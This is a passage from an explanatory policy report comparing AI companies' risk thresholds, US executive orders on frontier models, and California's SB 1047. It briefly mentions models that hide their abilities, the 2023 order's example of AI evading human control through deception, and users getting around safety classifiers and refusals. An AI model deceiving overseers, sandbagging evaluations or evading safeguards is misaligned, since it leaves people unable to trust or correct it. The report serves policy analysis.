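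The last step, deciding whether safeguards are good enough, is the vaguest. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, called the standard for High capabilities "super vague" and found it unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly precisely by comparison, but that definition can't determine whether a particular filter is adequate.

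### Which causes count

The companies agree more about the size of the harm than about its causes.

| Cause | Anthropic (to July 2026) | OpenAI (to April 2025) | Google DeepMind (to September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Since 2023 | Since 2023 | Biological since 2024, chemical since February 2025 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not among the current thresholds | Tracked from 2023; a research category since April 2025 | Since February 2025 | No |
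| Cyberattacks | Not among the current thresholds | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Yes |
| AI research by AI | Separate threshold since October 2024 | Separate category since April 2025 | Since 2024 | No |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | Tracked from 2023 to April 2025 | Since September 2025 | No |

The gap for cyberattacks in Anthropic's column is surprising, because the first OpenAI model to reach OpenAI's highest danger level did so for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic can study other risks, and it must assess cyber offence because it signed the EU's code of practice. But its policy has no separate threshold at which hacking skill triggers safeguards.

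Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical for persuasion, and could not release a model still rated high or critical after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so a finding of strong persuasive ability could no longer stop a release under the framework. When it released its o3 model a day later, the tracked categories were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

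OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm or its criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company planned to handle the risk in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures mostly apply to how people use a released model, whereas the framework had previously required a test before release. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

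Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). The old "critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not deal with such a model, even with advance warning. OpenAI's own o3 model, when asked about the reasoning, called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended listing persuasion at least as a research category.

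That recommendation identifies the weakest point in OpenAI's case. Ordinary political persuasion plausibly fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, since people can change their minds again, and it is hard to measure safely whether a model could talk someone into a disastrous decision. But OpenAI created its research categories partly for dangers it could not yet measure well. It put nuclear weapons and models that hide their abilities there, and could have added extreme persuasion.

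Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its framework. These are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company based the level on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

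Adding the manipulation level gave Google DeepMind staff a capability to test for and a reason to review a model's safeguards before launch. A chatbot that talked a million people into buying overpriced phone contracts would probably fall outside the level, because it would change behaviour on a large scale but not in a high-stakes setting. Industry objected to listing manipulation in the EU's code on the grounds that the risk depends on how a model is deployed, and that objection also applies to this level.

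OpenAI and Google DeepMind both aimed their frameworks at "severe" harm but reached opposite conclusions about manipulation within six months of each other. They differed because OpenAI applied extra criteria and because each company had its own view of what it could usefully test. The EU's code, which OpenAI and Google had both signed by August 2025, requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators, although its own framework no longer tracks it.

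### "Novel" and "non-novel" weapons

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
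| What it must be able to do | Significantly help them to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace a leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom they would otherwise need |
| Potential harm | "Catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain its "ASL-3" protections | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
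| Its recommendation for the industry | Stop individuals and small teams from using or stealing a model to cause catastrophic harm | Stop well-resourced attackers as well |

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, payments to people who find ways around those classifiers, and controls against theft of the model.

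If a model can guide a biology graduate through making a weapon that governments have known about for decades, it crosses the first threshold, and Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections in place. A later model would cross the second threshold if it could design a new and more dangerous agent, which previously required one of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic would then have to extend its protections to more kinds of request, which would probably mean refusing more questions from legitimate scientists. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

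A model could also greatly speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon without crossing either threshold. It would not cross the second if the team still needed the specialist, or the first if it did not help beginners.

Anthropic changed the upper threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crossed the threshold if it gave significant help to expert-backed teams making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording lowered the required harm to the level of COVID-19 but required the model to replace the scarce specialist, which is harder than giving significant help. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Whether more models will cross the threshold depends on which condition is harder to meet.

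OpenAI draws a similar distinction. It rates a model High if it can help novices with "known" threats, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous "novel" one. A model is also Critical if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, so a known agent can be enough to put a model in the top category. At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan for its upper threshold includes no such halt.

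### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies did contain a general promise of that kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this promise with a list of safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do, and a list of stronger safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

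Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In a forum discussion of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic argued that Anthropic could have written "conditional on other people also committing to equivalent policies" from the start if it had meant that. Version 2 did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk to the world, but the normal rule was to pause. OpenAI has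 had a comparable exception since April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared.

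The definition of "highly capable" narrows these promises further, because it covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist but could not speed up AI research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic could still choose to hold back such a model, and in April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

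For weapons, Anthropic has changed its promised response much more than the threshold that triggers it. Since October 2024, it has described the lower threshold in nearly the same words, as significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds". In 2024, Anthropic could not go ahead if a model crossed that threshold without the required safeguards. Since February 2026, the company has instead said that it expects to maintain its protections and will report on them.

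The threshold for AI research has changed more often. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote it in February, April and July 2026. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets it, which means that the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

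Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, so models improve as if compute had grown 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

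Under the July revision, AI must double the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened before Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much to the research. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, and AI kept it at the usual speed, only the first condition would be met.

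### Crossing the thresholds in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to test its top category in practice. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security, and also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs.

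On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation did not rule out a release, and OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for one. The framework's instruction to "halt further development" applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard requires.

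Anthropic's research threshold was harder to judge. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's statements, including its August estimate that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, but judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have passed the threshold already, based on METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy.

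On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its work, not on results from its existing models. The policy allowed this because it includes the words "observe or expect". A definition limited to observed progress would have delayed the finding until the faster research had produced its results. However, outsiders cannot fully check the forecasts behind the finding, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential.

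The finding also leaves unclear whether Anthropic's current models meet the threshold. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not, though it called this uncertain. Anthropic promises outside review of heavily redacted risk reports when they cover a "highly capable" model, so that promise may not yet apply if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead could apply sooner, because it also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

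When the threshold is met, the policy calls for a programme of work rather than a halt. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" in its November filing. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

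Anthropic then went further than its policy required. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause was narrower than the one the company had promised before February, which covered both development and deployment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposed laws to slow development, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

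## "Dual-use foundation model" and "covered frontier model" in US executive orders

Two US presidents have issued executive orders to give the government early knowledge of dangerous AI models. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models" and included a numerical threshold that any developer could check. Donald Trump's order of June 2026 applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies with a secret test. Executive orders direct federal agencies under powers they already have, so neither president needed Congress to approve his definition, and a successor could cancel it without a vote in Congress.

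### The 2023 description

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, that has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such risks:

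- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

The words "such as" before the list left room for other dangers. The July 2023 white paper on frontier AI had covered any highly capable foundation model that "could possess" dangerous capabilities. The order's definition was narrower, because the model had to have those capabilities already or need only a small modification to gain them. But companies had to report if they were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, which brought back much of the uncertainty of "could possess".

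A model met the definition even if its provider had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities. A chatbot that could explain how to make a pathogen but refused would still count. This makes sense for a security law, since users find ways around refusals and someone who steals the model can remove them with further training.

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls. An exporter compares a product's technical specifications with a published list and may need a licence if they match. Biden's order adopted the term without requiring a licence, so a developer that submitted its reports could still sell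 its model. The order also applied the term to dangers beyond military use, including attacks by private individuals and deception by the model itself.

### Why 10^26?

Because companies could not know before training whether a model would fit the description, the order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

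*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that 10^26 operations was the only test for a general-purpose model under Biden's order, whereas a model can be in the EU's stricter category without reaching the AI Act's threshold. Biden's order also counted integer operations, which the AI Act's presumption does not mention, so a developer could not escape the American threshold by doing more of the training in integer arithmetic.

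The description and the numbers did not cover the same models. Suppose a laboratory trained a protein model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

It would have to report the model, even though the model was too small and too specialised to fit the description. A general model with 100 billion parameters that was very good at hacking, but took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, would fit the description but would not have to be reported under the interim rule.

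The order does not explain either number. Three months earlier, the white paper had suggested 10^26 as a threshold that probably no model had reached, and training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that amount. Like the company pledges of July 2023, the 10^26 threshold was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. It spared companies from reporting on their current products, but those included GPT-4, the most capable model then available to the public.

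Models took longer to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations than the trend in training compute suggested. If compute had grown fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the leading model would have passed the threshold about 14 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was among the first released models to pass it. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4 and a month after Trump revoked the order.

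The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. A well-funded university could afford to reach the lower figure, which takes about 530 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a week. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 530,000 chips. A lower threshold is reasonable if a model trained only on genetic sequences can help design a pathogen even when a chatbot of the same size would be very weak. The white paper had left such specialised models to other laws.

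Companies also had to report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between its machines. Such a data centre could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The government would learn which companies could train a reportable model quickly, as well as which companies planned to train one.

### Reports and proposed rules

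The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans, who owned the model's parameters and how the parameters were protected against theft. They also had to report the results of adversarial tests, but they did not have to pass a test or wait for permission. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

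The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring developers to file reports, but the government did not publish them. That month the department also proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule for developers. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and required quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months. The bureau expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. Neither proposal had become a final rule when Biden left office.

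The same bureau administers export controls, and its January 2025 framework also used the 10^26 threshold, requiring a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more compute than that. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, expected enough of the framework to survive the change of president that companies should plan for it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the framework.

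### Revocation and a new name for the institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. According to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), he counted the duty to share safety tests among Biden's most "radical practices" and thought it could slow innovation and cede America's lead to China. This objection applies to any regulation of developers, so a better definition would not have answered it. Reports from 15 companies also seem unlikely to have slowed the industry much, unless they were a first step towards stricter rules. The order's compute threshold outlasted it because California reused the number in its own legislation.

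Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome.

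Four months earlier, Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The new American name contained neither word, but the centre's priorities still overlapped with the first two dangers in Biden's order. The renaming changed the reason for testing more than what was tested. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do.

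### "Covered frontier model" in the order of June 2026

The administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, and Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

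The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) puts "covered frontier model" in quotation marks but does not define it. Section 3 instead requires several agencies to develop a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

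That phrase is ambiguous. Read strictly, it lets the director choose the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies, and notes that this power lies with an intelligence official rather than a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department. The order "does not define" the term, as the Congressional Research Service says, but it does limit the term's scope, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would have fitted Biden's description but would fall outside Trump's category.

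A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer. The order also uses the term when it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

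The agencies finished the framework for this voluntary scheme at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" is broader than the order's "cyber capabilities", so if the report is accurate, officials could argue that a model with dangerous biological skills is also covered.

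Closed-source models are those whose developers do not release the parameters. Leaving out open models exempts Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, and a voluntary scheme could hardly bind Chinese companies. But the exemption also applies to American open models, and it reverses the logic of the 2023 definition, which covered models even if they had safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Safeguards fail most easily in open models, because users can remove them.

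The White House showed companies the final text at a meeting in August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work from memory. One person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can assume that their best model is covered. A smaller company with a model unusually good at finding software flaws has more reason to worry, particularly if it was not at the meeting.

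### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

The government restricted two models before the framework was in place. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public that week. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models.

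The directive applied to people inside the United States because export law covers "deemed exports". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California, for example, counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

Nothing public suggests that the label "covered frontier model" played any part in this. The agencies had until August to set the threshold, and the Commerce Department was using a separate power to require a licence for a particular product by writing to its maker. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter, which by Anthropic's account cited "national security authorities". Outsiders therefore could not check which capability had exceeded which limit.

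The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Four days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July under what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a "fragile truce". The Free Press Journal reported Anthropic's statement that researchers from the renamed centre had tested the company's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Safeguards seem to have helped decide whether customers could use a model in 2026, although they had made no difference to whether a model was dual-use under Biden's order.

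OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this. It had shared the partners' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" on social media. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Trump had made the same complaint about the Biden order.

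### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics with different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. In October, Conner (2026) used the same phrase in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, and asked which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

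Conner had set out the argument more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argues that the administration's steps together create a licensing regime, though no single step does, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. OpenAI "voluntarily" limited its model two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose two models.

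Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and developers choose whether to take part. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep America's lead in AI.

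Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on other powers, so the June directive does not contradict the clause's wording, although Conner calls it a "stark contradiction". This offers developers little reassurance, because the government can use export control to achieve what the clause appears to rule out. The critics' qualifier "de facto" is hardly needed for Fable and Mythos, which were subject to an actual licence requirement until Lutnick's letter lifted it. GPT-5.6 is a harder case because the argument depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which it did not.

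### A published number or a decision in each case

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | Secret threshold of cyber capability |
| Who applies it | The developer, from its own plans and records | The government, led by the NSA |
| When a developer can know | Before training | When the government tells it |
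| Open models | Included | Excluded, according to Axios |
| Developer's part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

A published threshold lets a company plan and check whether the government treats its competitors the same way. It also lets outsiders argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. But it measures only the size of the training run. By 2026, a 10^26 threshold would probably have covered several models with no unusual hacking ability, and officials could not have used it to tell that Mythos was different.

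A government that tests each model can respond to that difference. It also has reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worried US officials. But publishing a threshold can also work. OpenAI publishes the wording of its highest cyber threshold, and outsiders could compare that wording with what the company reported about Astra in September.

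Case-by-case decisions burden companies that cannot predict them. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" that shaped the industry without stating any rules, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking.

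Discretion also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who blocks one company's model but allows a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without a public standard, Anthropic's customers could not tell whether the action was a security decision or a reprisal. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

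The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which is meant to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and the choice of trusted partners. Asked why the framework was secret, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The security argument for hiding a hacking test does not apply to most of what the framework is meant to cover. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

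The two methods can be combined. A public compute threshold could determine which developers have to contact the government, and a classified test could then determine which of their models need closer review. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter in this way, and Biden's order partly did so by pairing a compute threshold with a description of the dangers. The NSA could then keep its test secret, while a small company would still know whether it had to contact the government.

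## "Covered model" and "critical harm" in California's vetoed SB 1047

While Biden's order was still in force, California's legislature tried to enact a law using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Two terms set the bill's scope. A "covered model" was one whose developer had duties under the bill, and a "critical harm" was the kind of disaster the developer had to guard against.

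The final version required the developer of a covered model to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan before training and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August and changed both terms.

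### From "or" to "and"

The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) that the largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations and showed "warning signs", so developers should start testing for dangerous capabilities above 10^26. The performance test was meant to keep the law current as developers learned to build more capable models with less compute.

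The committee found this second test unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Because nobody had yet released a model trained with 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to estimate how well such a model would perform.

On 5 June, Wiener replaced the performance test with a cost condition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended that day, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener had held a town hall six days earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that he was responding to pressure from start-ups. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the performance test in the May text was a way to include capable models that needed little compute, whereas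 the cost condition kept the bill from covering models that had become cheap to train.

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. The two texts then treat three imaginary models as follows:

| Model | Compute | Training cost | May text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model trained in 2024 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered | Covered |
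| Model of the same size, 2.1 years later | 1.5 × 10^26 | $75 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient model that performs like a 2024 model trained with ten times the compute | 10^25 | $10 million or less | Covered | Not covered |

The start-ups had a reason to dislike the May text. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every year, as in an example from the 2023 white paper on frontier AI, it falls to an eighth in three years. Over the same period, the price of compute falls to about 37 percent of its starting level. Matching a $100 million model would then cost less than $5 million. Many start-ups could afford that, and the May text would have covered them all.

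The May text let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" by showing that its model had no dangerous capabilities, for example because it was no more capable than an existing model that clearly lacked them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) abolished this exemption in June, reasoning that it made little sense to treat large models as inherently risky and then excuse some of them. After that, developers had the full set of duties for every covered model, so the threshold for coverage mattered more.

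### Who could change which number

The Assembly committee also wanted the compute threshold to be adjustable. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and overwhelm the regulator. It therefore let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, change the threshold in either direction from 2027. In August, legislators removed the Division from the bill and gave this power to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

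| Number in the final text | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations for a new model | Government Operations Agency, yearly, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models |
| 3 × 10^25 operations for a fine-tuned model | The same |
| $100 million and $10 million in training cost | The legislature, apart from adjustments for inflation |
| $500 million in damage | The legislature, apart from adjustments for inflation |

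The agency could have narrowed the law much more easily than it could have widened it. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would not have brought in models of that size, because they would have cost only about $10 million to train, too little to meet the law's cost condition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the compute test could exclude models that met the cost condition but could not bring in models that did not.

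The Board of Frontier Models would have been a check on the power to decide who was covered. The Assembly committee proposed five members, which the final text increased to nine. The governor would have appointed five: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

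### Fine-tuned copies and open models

The bill also covered responsibility for a published model after someone else had trained it further. Under the May text, a modified copy remained a "derivative" no matter how much others had changed it, and the original developer had to take precautions against its misuse. The June amendments added a threshold for fine-tuning compute, first set at 25 percent of the original compute and then at 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who used at least that much to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one.

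The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to that limit. OpenAI suggested in its guidance that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

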